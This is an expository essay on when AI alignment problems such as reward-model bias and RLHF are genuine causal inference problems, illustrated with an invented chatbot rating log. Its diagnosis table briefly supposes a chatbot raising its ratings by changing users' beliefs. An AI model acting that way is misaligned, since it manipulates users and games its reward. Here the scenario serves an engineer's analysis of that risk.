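# Which AI alignment problems are causal inference problems, and which only look causal

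## What separates a causal question from a prediction question?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as prescribing a drug to patients or changing how a chatbot answers its users. Statisticians, epidemiologists and economists developed much of it because they often have to learn about an action from records of people who chose it for themselves. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users want, and its researchers have borrowed much of the vocabulary of causal inference. They write that a system has picked up "spurious" features, that human preferences are "confounded", or that a robust system needs "causal" knowledge. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) recasts the training of language models on human preferences as a causal problem. Sometimes the borrowed words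 refer to a real statistical problem with known remedies, and sometimes they mean little more than that a system learned the wrong thing.

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data science into description, prediction and what it calls counterfactual prediction, which uses data to predict how the world would look if something had been different. The same hospital records might be used to answer both a prediction question, such as which patients will die within a year, and a causal question, such as how many would survive if surgeons operated on all of them.

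Something can predict an outcome well without causing it. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, gives the example of software that detects birds in forest photographs. Photographers mostly capture birds while they are perched, so a horizontal branch near the bottom of the picture suggests that a bird is present. The branch helps the software detect a bird even when leaves hide part of it, but adding a branch to the picture would not add a bird.

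### Data, target and estimand

The data distribution is the probability distribution that produced the recorded data, including whatever determined which action, text or rater appeared in each record. The target distribution is the one the question is about. The two often differ. Cho imagines a program that learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms in the winter of 2021, when the disease was rampant, and is still used in the winter of 2024. Its estimates still reflect the old infection rate, so it diagnoses the disease too often. The statistician Ilya Shpitser has proposed that a gap between the data and target distributions marks a causal problem, but this example has such a gap even though nobody has acted on anything.

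An estimand is the exact quantity a researcher wants to learn, and a careful researcher writes it down before choosing a method. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a trial of antibiotics in elderly people infected with plague. One investigator compares deaths within a year and finds that antibiotics cut them by 95%. A colleague compares deaths within a hundred years and finds no effect, since by then everybody in both groups has died. Neither made a mistake, because they had different estimands. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) point out in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that the data and the algorithm don't determine the estimand, and that an instruction such as "estimate the treatment effect" doesn't specify the population, the comparison or the time point.

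The usual causal estimand is the average causal effect, which is the average outcome in the target population if everyone received the treatment minus the average if nobody did. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) recommends teaching it as the effect an ideal randomised experiment would measure.

### Interventions and potential outcomes

An intervention, written do(a), sets a variable to a value regardless of what would normally determine it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as their example. People with more schooling or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Write L for schooling and motivation, A for enrolment and Y for employment. A small model has one equation for L, one that makes A depend on L, and one that makes Y depend on L and A. To represent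 an intervention, the analyst replaces the equation for A with A = 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

The employment rate among people who enrolled is E[Y | A = 1], where E stands for an average. The rate if an agency enrolled everybody is E[Y | do(A = 1)], which can differ. Using do(A = 1) also assumes that the other equations stay the same. Wang and colleagues note that giving a treatment can change how people behave or how they report the outcome, and then the equation for Y changes.

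Potential outcomes are another notation for much the same idea. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the training and Y(0) without it, and nobody ever observes both. The effect on one particular person therefore generally can't be known, so researchers estimate averages instead. Even an average effect is well defined only if "the treatment" is one definite thing. Hernán and Robins give weight gain as an example where it isn't. Gaining twenty kilograms by eating more may affect the heart differently from gaining twenty by exercising less, so "the effect of gaining weight" has no single value. "The effect of a technical answer" raises the same concern, since there are many ways to write one.

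Questions asked in hindsight are even harder. Suppose a player will win $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, calls heads, and loses. On average, calling heads wins as much as calling tails. But this coin came up tails, so calling tails would have won the player $10,000. Wang and colleagues, who discuss this bet, reserve the word "counterfactual" for hindsight questions and warn that answering them typically requires stronger assumptions, which are often untestable.

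### Confounders and randomisation

A confounder influences both which action is taken and the outcome, so the two are associated beyond any effect of the action on the outcome. Suppose aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, but doctors prescribe it mostly to patients at high risk of cardiovascular death. In the records, people on aspirin may then die one and a half times as often as people without it. The numbers come from Hernán and Robins, who add that a physician who withheld aspirin because of such records could expect to be sued for malpractice.

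Randomisation removes confounding by choosing the action at random. The same textbook describes an experiment to test whether one person's looking up at the sky makes passers-by look up. The experimenter flips a coin as each pedestrian approaches, looking up on heads and straight ahead on tails. In the example, 55% of pedestrians look up after heads and 1% after tails. Someone who only watched pairs of pedestrians could not rule out that both looked up because of a loud noise overhead. The coin flip rules out this explanation, because neither noises nor anything about the pedestrians affects how the coin lands.

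### Identification and overlap

Without random assignment, a researcher has to show that the estimand could be computed from unlimited data of the kind available, under stated assumptions. This is called identification. Sosa and Betancourt define it by comparing possible states of the world. The data identify a target if the target has the same value in any two states that would produce the same data distribution.

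They prove that where this fails, no method can be relied on to reach the right answer as the data grow. If two states have identical data distributions but different true answers, any procedure behaves the same way in both because it receives the same data. A procedure that converges on the true answer in one state therefore converges on that same answer in the other, where it is false. More data of the same kind or more computing power won't help, but a new study design, outside evidence, a stronger assumption or a different target can. Without any of these, one can honestly report only a range of possible answers.

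The standard assumptions for estimating average effects are that the treatment is well defined, that the data include every confounder, and that there is overlap. Overlap means that every case that matters in the target distribution has some probability of appearing in the data. If surgeons transplant a heart into every patient in critical condition, the hospital has no data on how such patients fare without a transplant. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) describes how overlap fails when some characteristic of a person makes the treatment nearly certain.

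A researcher can often check overlap by looking for empty cells in a table, but there is no similar check that the data include every confounder. That would require the outcomes people would have had under the treatment they did not get, and those are missing. Hernán and Robins call the conditions "often heroic" outside experiments. Other routes to identification also require assumptions, though different ones.

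### Reward models and human feedback

Developers of language models would like them to write text that people find good. Since nobody has a formula for good text, they collect judgements. In the common arrangement a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model is a model trained on many such judgements, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

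P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all recorded pairs. Because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of them, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores.

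Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to train the language model. The language model serves as a policy, which is a rule for choosing texts, usually with some randomness. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar translate this into potential outcomes. The prompt and the pair of answers are the treatment, and the recorded choice is the outcome. Each person has a potential choice for every pair they might have read, but almost all of these choices go unrecorded. This matters in practice because RLHF changes what the policy writes, so users read a different mix of texts from the one the raters judged.

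### Experts and novices, worked through

Take a chatbot with 1,000 users, half of them experts and half novices. Each user receives one answer, technical or plain, and either approves of it or does not. (Feedback on single answers is simpler to follow than comparisons of pairs, and developers can train a reward model on it too.) Experts receive technical answers 90% of the time, novices 10% of the time. Experts approve of 80% of technical answers and novices of 20%. Both groups approve of 60% of plain ones. With no luck either way, the log looks like this:

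| Users | Answer | Answers given | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | technical | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Experts | plain | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Novices | technical | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Novices | plain | 450 | 270 | 60% |

Across all the rows, technical answers won 370 approvals out of 500, or 74%, and plain answers won 300 out of 500, or 60%. Technical answers look better by 14 points.

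Now suppose the company gives everybody technical answers. The 500 experts approve 80% of the time and the 500 novices 20% of the time, which makes 500 approvals from 1,000 users, or 50%. Plain answers for everybody would get 60% approval. The ranking has reversed because expertise, the confounder, influences both which answer a user gets and whether the user likes it.

The adjustment formula recovers the 50% from the log. Wang and colleagues give it in this form, where l runs over the values of the confounder L:

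P(Y = 1 | do(a)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = a, L = l) × P(L = l)

The formula weights the approval rate within each group by that group's share of all users. For technical answers, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The raw average in the log differs only because it weights the same two approval rates by each group's share of the users who got technical answers, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For plain answers, the weights make no difference because both groups like them equally.

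Importance weighting gives the same result. Experts had a 90% chance of getting a technical answer, so each of their technical answers is weighted by 1/0.9. Novices had a 10% chance, so each of theirs is weighted by 10. The 360 expert approvals become 400 and the 10 novice approvals become 100, for a total of 500 out of a reweighted 1,000. Hernán and Robins prove that the two methods always agree when there is overlap. In their example of twenty patients, 7 of the 13 who received a heart transplant died, compared with 3 of the 7 who did not. Transplants look harmful because patients in critical condition were more likely to receive one. After adjustment, the risk of death is 50% with or without a transplant.

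It would be wrong to conclude that 74% is a mistake. If the chatbot goes on choosing answers as it did in the log, then 74% is the correct forecast of how many technical answers will win approval next month, and somebody who "corrected" it to 50% would be off by 24 points. The target decides which number is right, and the same log supports several:

| Target | Approval |
|---|---|
| Technical answers, with answers chosen as in the log | 74% |
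| All answers, chosen as in the log | 67% |
| Technical answers for everybody | 50% |
| Plain answers for everybody | 60% |
| Technical answers for experts, plain for novices | 70% |

Errors arise when a developer uses the number for one target to make a decision about another. Suppose a reward model is trained on this log with no information about the user. It will score technical answers above plain ones, since 74% is higher than 60%. A policy trained to score well on it will write technical answers for everyone, and overall approval will fall from 67% to 50%. Collecting ten times as many ratings under the same rule would not reduce the error. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar case, in which medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and happen to like them. The numbers here are invented, so they don't show how often real feedback data have this pattern.

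The adjustment worked because the log records who is an expert. Without that column, the effect is no longer identified. The log would show only that half the answers were technical, with 74% approval, and half were plain, with 60%. It would be identical if a coin flip had determined each answer's style and 74% of all users liked technical text. The company should switch to technical answers in that case, but not in the original one.

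The log does still set limits. Approvals of technical answers by people who got them amount to 37% of all users. The other half of the users, who got plain answers, might have liked technical ones anywhere from never to always, so the rate under technical answers for everybody lies between 37% and 87%. (In the original example they would have liked them 26% of the time, and 37 plus half of 26 makes 50.)

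Recording expertise is not enough if the log lacks overlap. If experts always got technical answers and novices never did, the row for novices reading technical text would be empty, and we could not compute the formula, which uses a value from that row.

### Causal questions without a causal inference problem

"What would approval be if everyone got technical answers?" is a causal question because it is about the effect of an action. It becomes a causal inference problem only when we cannot read that effect directly from the data. Suppose the company flips a fair coin for each user to decide whether they get technical or plain answers. Experts then make up about half of each group, and the raw average approval is about 50% for technical answers and 60% for plain ones. Because this is a randomised trial, these averages answer the causal question directly, and no causal inference problem arises.

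Hernán, Hsu and Healy observe that causal analysis ranges from elementary arithmetic, in a trial where everyone complies and nobody drops out, to elaborate techniques for observational data. Cho has a section titled "Causal Inference can be Trivial", where the trivial case is ordinary regression on plentiful data with every confounder recorded and every combination present. He grants that real data rarely meet these conditions. The example of the experts and novices falls in between, with a log that presents a causal inference problem solvable in one line of arithmetic.

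*Causal Inference Isn't Special* (Fernández-Loría, 2025) goes further, arguing that causal inference is simply prediction under a shift in distribution. He argues that it is hard because the way people came to be treated may have made the observed outcomes unrepresentative. Textbooks tend to attribute the difficulty to the missing potential outcome, but prediction routinely deals with unobserved outcomes too. The example supports his account. Of the users who got technical answers, 74% liked them, while 26% of the other users would have, and the task is to predict the second group's outcomes from the first's.

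Even on his account, the causal case differs in practice because its shift comes from a rule for assigning treatments, which the analyst sometimes knows. If the company's own software chose the answer style at random, with the 90% and 10% chances depending only on expertise, the log is already a randomised experiment with different probabilities for each group. The analyst has to assume that expertise is the only confounder only if users picked the style themselves.

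Even with randomisation, Cho requires that the effect stay stable during the trial and that the population stay the same afterwards. The first condition fails if, say, people in a vaccine trial learn that they received the placebo and start to take more care. The second fails if a company tests a chatbot on a group in which half the users are experts, then sells it to schools, where perhaps one user in five is. If 80% of experts and 20% of other users approve of technical answers, the trial will put approval at 50%. That figure will be wrong for the schools even if nothing confounded the trial, because approval there will be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%.

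## Is a gap between data and target enough to make a problem causal?

Shpitser stated his criterion around the end of 2021 on the online forum LessWrong, in reply to a grant proposal for learning human preferences with causal representation learning. These methods try to recover causal variables from raw data such as images or text. Shpitser wrote that a problem is causal when we are interested in a "larger" distribution but have data only on a "smaller" one. He added that many problems look causal but turn out not to be, at least in any interesting way, once someone formalises them properly.

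When the proposer asked for examples, he said that ordinary prediction is not causal, and neither is much of the interesting work on algorithmic fairness. He also excluded classical reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, because it has no confounding. He counted as causal various extensions of reinforcement learning, along with domain adaptation (making a model trained in one setting work in another), covariate shift (where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same) and semi-supervised learning (which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones). He thought it more or less impossible to use the tools of data science to predict what happens if an AI system does something nobody foresaw, because there are no data.

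These were quick comments in a forum thread, and Shpitser did not define "larger". His verdicts also don't obviously follow from one rule. He excludes reinforcement learning because it lacks confounding, but he includes covariate shift, which doesn't need confounding either. Anyone applying the criterion to alignment first has to decide what kind of gap it is about.

### Three readings of the criterion

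The loosest reading counts any difference between the data distribution and the target distribution.

We can read "larger" more literally by treating the gap as a matter of missing values. The target is then a distribution over everything that could have been recorded, including potential outcomes, and the data are the values that remain when some are missing.

The intervention reading is the strictest. It requires the target to differ from the data because somebody sets a variable that something else determined when the data arose. This fits the way Wang and colleagues define causal inference, as the study of the consequences of interventions. Yiu, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *Causal predictive inference and target trial emulation*, supply a notation for it. They distinguish an observational regime, O, from an experimental regime, E, which is a hypothetical trial that assigns treatments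 at random across the whole population. Confounding then means that

P(Y | T, O) ≠ P(Y | T, E)

where T is the treatment and Y the outcome. For the chatbot with expert and novice users, approval of technical answers is 74% in O and 50% in E. The definition needs no potential outcomes, since it mentions only what people would observe in the trial.

### Four test cases

Suppose a company asks 1,000 users whether they are satisfied with its chatbot. Of these, 600 are satisfied and 400 are not, but satisfied users reply 25% of the time and dissatisfied ones 75% of the time. The company receives 150 favourable replies and 300 unfavourable ones, so it measures 33% satisfaction when the true figure is 60%. The data differ from the target and 550 values are missing, which makes this a causal problem on both of the looser readings. It isn't causal on the intervention reading, since the company wants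 to know how satisfied its users already are and isn't proposing to change anything.

It is possible to make the survey look causal. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models*, treat replying as if it were a treatment, R, that an analyst could set to 1 for everybody. A user's satisfaction becomes a potential outcome, L(1), the answer the company would have on file if that user had replied. Its distribution is

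P(L(1) = l) = P(L = l, R = 1) / P(R = 1 | L(1) = l)

For satisfied users this gives 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6, the right answer. This is importance weighting again, with replies in place of answer styles. But the company probably doesn't know the reply rates in the denominator. The same 450 replies would arrive if everybody replied 45% of the time and only a third of users were satisfied. Without any assumptions, satisfaction could be anywhere between 15% and 70%. Statisticians call it self-censoring when a value influences whether it goes missing. It is common in surveys about income.

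Problems of covariate shift are also causal on both looser readings but not on the intervention reading. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) studies HIV risk in a South African cohort, with labelled data from urban and rural communities and peri-urban communities as the target. Community HIV prevalence differs sharply between source and target, but people with the same recorded characteristics seem to face similar risks in both. The chatbot sold to schools, where fewer users are experts, is another example, provided that experts and novices there have the same tastes as elsewhere. Nobody is setting anyone's expertise or HIV exposure, so on the intervention reading both problems are forecasts for a different population.

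These problems can still be hard. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the shift is unknown, any method that guarantees its error rate at every sample size, whatever the distribution, must give nearly useless predictions. For almost any possible outcome, there is some chance that the predicted range includes it. Qiu and colleagues instead use a guarantee that becomes accurate as the amount of data grows.

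The company may need to extrapolate to new people or to new kinds of answers. Suppose the log contains only adults' ratings of written answers, and the company wants to know how ten-year-olds would rate the same answers, or how adults would rate spoken ones. On the intervention reading, only the question about spoken answers is causal, because the company would be changing the answers. But classifying the questions this way doesn't help the company answer them. The log has no children and no spoken answers, so overlap fails in both cases, and Shpitser's remark about having no data applies equally to both. The proposer replied by pointing to transportability analysis, which works out when findings from one setting carry over to another. That analysis requires an assumption about what the two settings share, and the company can't get that assumption from a log that covers only one of them.

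A randomised trial is causal on every reading. A coin flip decides who gets technical answers in the data, whereas a company decides in the target, and we observe only one of each person's two potential outcomes. Yet comparing the raw averages is enough to answer the question. So even the strictest reading can be used to identify causal questions, but not to work out which of them are hard.

| Case | Any difference | Missing values | Intervention |
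|---|---|---|---|
| Survey with silent users | causal | causal | not causal |
| Covariate shift | causal | causal | not causal |
| Extrapolation | causal | causal | causal only if an action creates the new cases |
| Randomised trial | causal | causal | causal |

Semi-supervised learning counts as causal under only one of the two looser readings. If a developer picks 1,000 emails at random out of a million and has them labelled, the labelled emails have the same distribution as the rest, but 999,000 labels are missing. Shpitser counts semi-supervised learning as causal, which suggests that he had missing values in mind. But he doesn't count reinforcement learning as causal, even though a reinforcement learner never sees the outcomes of the actions it did not take. None of the three readings fits all of his classifications.

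### Is missing data causal?

In 2018 Shpitser had taken a different view of missing data, in a comment on *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Jacob Steinhardt's post about models that predict well but are wrong about hidden quantities such as a person's values. Shpitser wrote that causal and counterfactual reasoning overlap but neither contains the other. He gave missing data as an example of counterfactual reasoning that isn't causal, and the work of the statistician Philip Dawid, on which Yiu and colleagues build, as an example of causal reasoning that isn't counterfactual. But by 2022 he and three co-authors had written *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models*, which develops the idea that missing data problems are a form of causal inference. Semi-supervised learning is a missing data problem, because some of the labels are missing.

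The conflict is partly about words, and the 2022 paper contains most of what is needed to resolve it. A treatment that people either get or don't get has two potential outcomes per person, but a missing value has only one, such as the satisfaction a user would report if they replied. There is no second value to compare it with, so there is no effect of replying to estimate. A missing data problem can be written in the notation of interventions without being about the effect of an action.

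The difference also matters for methods. *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* (2025), by the same four authors, discusses a case that amounts to a survey with two questions, where whether people answer each question depends on their true answer to the other. An analyst can handle the missing answers by estimating both reply rates in parallel, each among people who answered the other question, and then dividing by their product. The authors know of no standard causal problem that calls for this step. The usual causal argument would try to recover the answers to question two by adjusting for the answers to question one, which fails because some of those are missing too. Someone who treats every survey as a causal inference problem may therefore conclude that the data can't answer a question when they can.

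The authors acknowledge that such assumptions are shaky. They write that it is usually more plausible that something unmeasured influences both the answer and whether it goes missing, and they ask whether analysts assume otherwise because they believe it or for "identification's sake". Their kind of argument never works for self-censoring, as in the satisfaction survey, so an analyst needs extra information, such as a follow-up measurement.

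### Causal inference as a kind of prediction

Fernández-Loría argues that causal inference is prediction under a shift in distribution, and that the distinction between causal and predictive problems therefore matters less than it seems to. On this view, the weights that epidemiologists use to adjust for confounding do the same job as the weights that machine learning researchers use in domain adaptation. He thinks the two groups differ mainly in habit, since causal researchers state their assumptions and predictive modellers often don't.

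The mathematics supports him. Qiu and colleagues show that if the data include every confounder and there is overlap, predicting how untreated people would have fared with treatment is exactly a covariate shift problem. The weight for a treated person with characteristics x is

(1 − g(x)) / g(x) × P(treated) / P(untreated)

where g(x) is the chance that such a person gets the treatment. In the chatbot log, half of all users got technical answers, so the second factor is 1. For experts g is 0.9 and the weight is 1/9, while for novices g is 0.1 and the weight is 9. The experts' 360 approvals of technical answers therefore count as 40 and the novices' 10 count as 90. That makes 130 approvals out of a reweighted 500, or 26%, which is how often the users who got plain answers would have liked technical ones.

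Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Formalising causal inference as prediction on a target population*, compare two finite groups of people, one observed and one targeted, without using an abstract probability distribution. They use a model that predicts the outcome of each treatment from a person's characteristics. They assume that the model's average prediction differs between the groups by at most a small amount ε, and that its errors in the target group average to within a small amount δ of zero. The average prediction in the observed group is then within ε + δ of the true average outcome in the target group.

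Suppose everyone at the schools gets technical answers. Experts like 80% of them, as before, but novices there like 25% instead of 20%, so true approval is 36%. The model from the original trial predicts an average of 50% for the trial's users and 32% for the schools' users. The company's 50% estimate was therefore 14 points too high overall. Using the wrong mix of users raised it by 18 points, and missing the school novices' different tastes lowered it by 4.

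The approach is attractive mainly because errors like this can be traced afterwards. Höltgen and Williamson complain that researchers work hard to estimate an effect correctly for the people they studied, then neglect whether it holds for anyone else. They cite a count in which only 11% of the experimental studies in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019 formally analysed whether the results would carry over. Still, the company can check its predictions only for what it tried, so if no school user gets a plain answer, its prediction for plain answers stays untested.

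Both papers make a good case that causal inference is a kind of prediction under a changed distribution. But the loosest reading of Shpitser's criterion also requires every such prediction to be causal, which doesn't follow. The satisfaction survey involves a changed distribution but isn't about the effect of an action. The prediction view also still needs interventions. Fernández-Loría's target variables are the outcomes with and without treatment, so somebody has to say what the treatment is before there is anything to predict.

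### What observed data cannot settle

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do(a) notation, uses a different criterion. In *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (2010), he calls a concept associational if it can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal if it can't. Correlation and regression are associational, while confounding, effects and spurious correlation are causal. For example, we can't tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Shpitser's 2018 comment gives a similar example, in which siblings' eye colours are strongly associated but neither causes the other.

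Pearl also holds that an analyst's prior beliefs about a correlation matter less as the sample grows, but that causal assumptions still matter however large it gets, and that only an experiment can check them. If he is right, no amount of passively collected data can show that the feature a reward model relies on most is spurious in the causal sense.

A more precise version of this view starts from a hierarchy of questions. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, distinguish three levels, each of which requires more detailed information than the one below. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate them with an imaginary drug:

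- **Association.** Among people who took the drug 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't.
- **Intervention.** If everyone took it 25% would survive, and if nobody did 40% would. The drug harms most people, but doctors gave it mainly to the ones it helps.
- **Counterfactuals.** Of the people who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment can measure this directly, because these patients are already dead.

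Someone with a complete model of the drug and the doctors could calculate all of these numbers. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes moving down the hierarchy as a kind of projection, in which the higher level determines the lower one and some information is lost. That gives "larger" and "smaller" a definite meaning, which may well be the one Shpitser intended, since he helped develop the hierarchy.

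Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which is about inferring facts at a higher level of the hierarchy from facts at a lower one. For a given causal model, the higher level collapses into the lower one if every model that agrees with it on everything at the lower level also agrees with it on everything at the higher level. The theorem says that if we drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of a collapse would be zero.

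Suppose half of all patients get a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. In one world, a coin decides who gets the treatment, a second coin decides who recovers, and the treatment does nothing. In another, patients get the treatment when two hidden coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads, and the treatment would also cure those whose first coin is tails and second is heads. But those patients never get it, because their coins don't match. Both worlds produce the same records. If a hospital treated everybody, half would recover in the first world and three quarters in the second.

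The result is even stronger for the step from association to intervention, because observational data can never determine the effects of every intervention. If the observed variables are related, the proof builds a rival model in which a single hidden variable drives all of them and none affects another. If they are unrelated, it adds an effect that doesn't change the observed data. Experiments can sometimes determine every counterfactual, as with a switch that always turns on its light, but a typical model can be changed slightly so that its counterfactuals differ while the result of every experiment stays the same.

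This upper limit applies to the randomised chatbot trial. The trial shows that 50% of users approve of technical answers and 60% approve of plain ones. The share who would approve of both could be anything from 10% to 50%. The share who would approve only of plain answers, and so would lose out from a switch to technical ones, could therefore also be anything from 10% to 50%. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates the hierarchy in terms of potential outcomes so that researchers can tell which level an estimand like this belongs to.

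Assumptions about the causal structure often let researchers infer effects from observations, so Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result.

Pearl and Fernández-Loría disagree less than they seem to. Both think that drawing conclusions from data requires assumptions, and Pearl adds that some of these must be about causes. For the chatbot, the crucial assumption is that experts would like technical answers just as often if the company imposed them as they did under the old rule. Ratings collected under the old rule can't confirm this assumption, whether we call it predictive or causal.

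### A test for alignment problems

A gap between data and target is therefore necessary for a causal inference problem but not sufficient. The gap has to come from an intervention, and the way actions were chosen has to stand between the data and its effect. A more useful test starts by writing down the estimand, which is also the first step in Pearl's own procedure. For a new language model it might be average approval among next year's users if the new model writes all the answers. The next step is to ask why the existing data don't already provide that number. There are five common answers:

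| Diagnosis | Chatbot example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Experts get more technical answers and also like them more | Recording expertise and adjusting for it, or randomising |
| Shift with overlap | Schools have fewer experts, but the log covers both groups | Reweighting the groups |
| Wrong label | Users approve of answers that sound right, and the company wants answers that are right | Measuring correctness |
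| Underdetermination | Every technical answer in the log is also long, so users may be reacting to either | Data in which the two come apart, or a further assumption |
| Reasoning from a known structure | An engineer knows that answers can change users' beliefs, and asks whether the chatbot could raise its ratings that way | Working through the assumed structure |

Only confounding requires causal inference in the strict sense. Reasoning from a known structure is also causal, but it takes the causes as given and estimates nothing. The categories can overlap, and one system may have several of these problems. For example, an unrecorded confounder also leaves the answer underdetermined, but it makes sense to call the problem confounding because the remedy is to record or change how the answers are chosen. The satisfaction survey is a shift with overlap if the company knows how often satisfied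 and dissatisfied users reply. Otherwise, it is underdetermined.

When the diagnosis is unclear, it helps to imagine the trial that Yiu and colleagues describe, in which the whole target population takes part, answers are assigned at random and the same label is recorded as before. If the result would still mislead the company, the label is wrong. If the result would answer the company's question, the company can ask how its existing data differ from the trial's. A difference in how users got their answers points to confounding, and a difference in the mix of users points to a shift. If the existing data include none of the cases that matter, the answer is underdetermined, and the company will have to collect those cases or assume something about them.

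## Does reinforcement learning need causal inference?

A reinforcement learner comes close to running a randomised trial, which is why Shpitser did not count classical reinforcement learning as causal. The estimand, the average reward under a given policy, is a causal quantity, but the learner can usually estimate it from its own experience without any special method.

### Sampling as randomisation

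A language model reads a context, meaning the prompt and any earlier conversation. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one with a random number generator. Write X for the context, A for the answer, R for the reward, N for the random numbers and U for everything else that affects the reward, such as the user's expertise. A depends only on X and N, while R depends on X, A and U. The random numbers are independent of both X and U. Among conversations with the same context, the answer the model happened to draw therefore carries no information about U, and so

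P(R | A = a, X = x) = P(R | do(A = a), X = x)

Expertise can still influence the answer, but only through the prompt. Experts may use jargon and get jargon back. An expert and a novice who type the same prompt have the same chance of a technical answer, so expertise doesn't bias a comparison of answers to the same prompt.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, reach the same equation by a different argument. They argue that a learner acting for itself has access to every cause of its actions, so there can be no hidden confounder. In their example, a player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper is unfit. Half of all players are healthy and half of all goalkeepers are fit. A coach who can't see players' health observes that half of all shots go in. If the coach ordered every player near the goal to shoot, only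 a quarter would score, because half of them would be injured. Healthy players who know their condition expect to score half the time, whether they choose to shoot or are ordered to.

This version of the argument doesn't depend on randomness. But a player who always shoots when healthy never learns how passing while healthy would have turned out. Sampling answers removes confounding and also provides overlap, at least for answers the policy gives reasonably often.

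Policy-gradient algorithms rely on this equality. If π is the policy and y an answer to prompt x, the average reward J changes with the model's parameters at the rate

∇J = E[R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

where the average runs over prompts and over answers that the policy itself writes. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, attribute the algorithm to a 1992 paper. Each update makes a sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, name OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as landmark systems that grew out of this framework. In RLHF, R is the reward model's score.

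The chatbot with expert and novice users shows what the formula estimates. Suppose the chatbot knows nothing about its users and writes a technical answer with probability p. An approved technical answer adds 1/p to the estimated gradient, and an approved plain one subtracts 1/(1 − p). Since 50% of all users approve of technical answers and 60% of plain ones, the average is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. This is exactly the average causal effect of a technical answer on approval, and the algorithm finds it without a causal diagram or any adjustment. (If approval is the wrong thing to reward, it is still the correct effect on approval.)

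Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) hold in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that every standard reinforcement learning setting implicitly encodes a causal model, and that causal knowledge is indispensable for a wider class of tasks. The first claim is compatible with Shpitser's, because a problem can have a causal model and no confounding. The wider tasks go beyond the classical setting and include learning from confounded records before experimenting, deciding which variables to act on, and imitating an expert without seeing the rewards. Schulte and Poupart agree that hindsight questions need a causal model even when the learner acts for itself.

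The equality holds given the whole context, but a learner may come to ignore part of it. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes an agent that sees a signal at the start and later gets a reward that depends on both the signal and the agent's location. Under the best policy, the signal determines the route, so the agent can predict the reward from its location alone and safely forget the signal. That prediction can fail if something pushes the agent onto another route. The paper calls this "policy confounding" because the policy itself links the signal to the location. Random actions break that link, so the remedy is more varied experience.

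### Learning from another policy's answers

The policy that generated the answers often differs slightly from the one that learns from them. Han and Hu explain that developers typically generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can compute different probabilities from identical parameters. The copy that generates text may also be a few updates behind the copy being trained. A company may also want to know how a new model would do before releasing it, when it only has ratings of the old one.

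Let old(y | x) and new(y | x) be the two policies' probabilities of answering prompt x with y. The value of the new policy is the average reward if it wrote all the answers:

V(new) = Σ P(x) Σ new(y | x) × E[R | x, do(y)]

The first sum runs over prompts and the second over answers. Because the old policy sampled its answers from recorded prompts, E[R | x, y] from the log can replace E[R | x, do(y)]. Multiplying and dividing by old(y | x) then gives

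V(new) = Σ P(x) Σ old(y | x) × [new(y | x) / old(y | x)] × E[R | x, y] = E_old[(new / old) × R]

The only further requirement is overlap.

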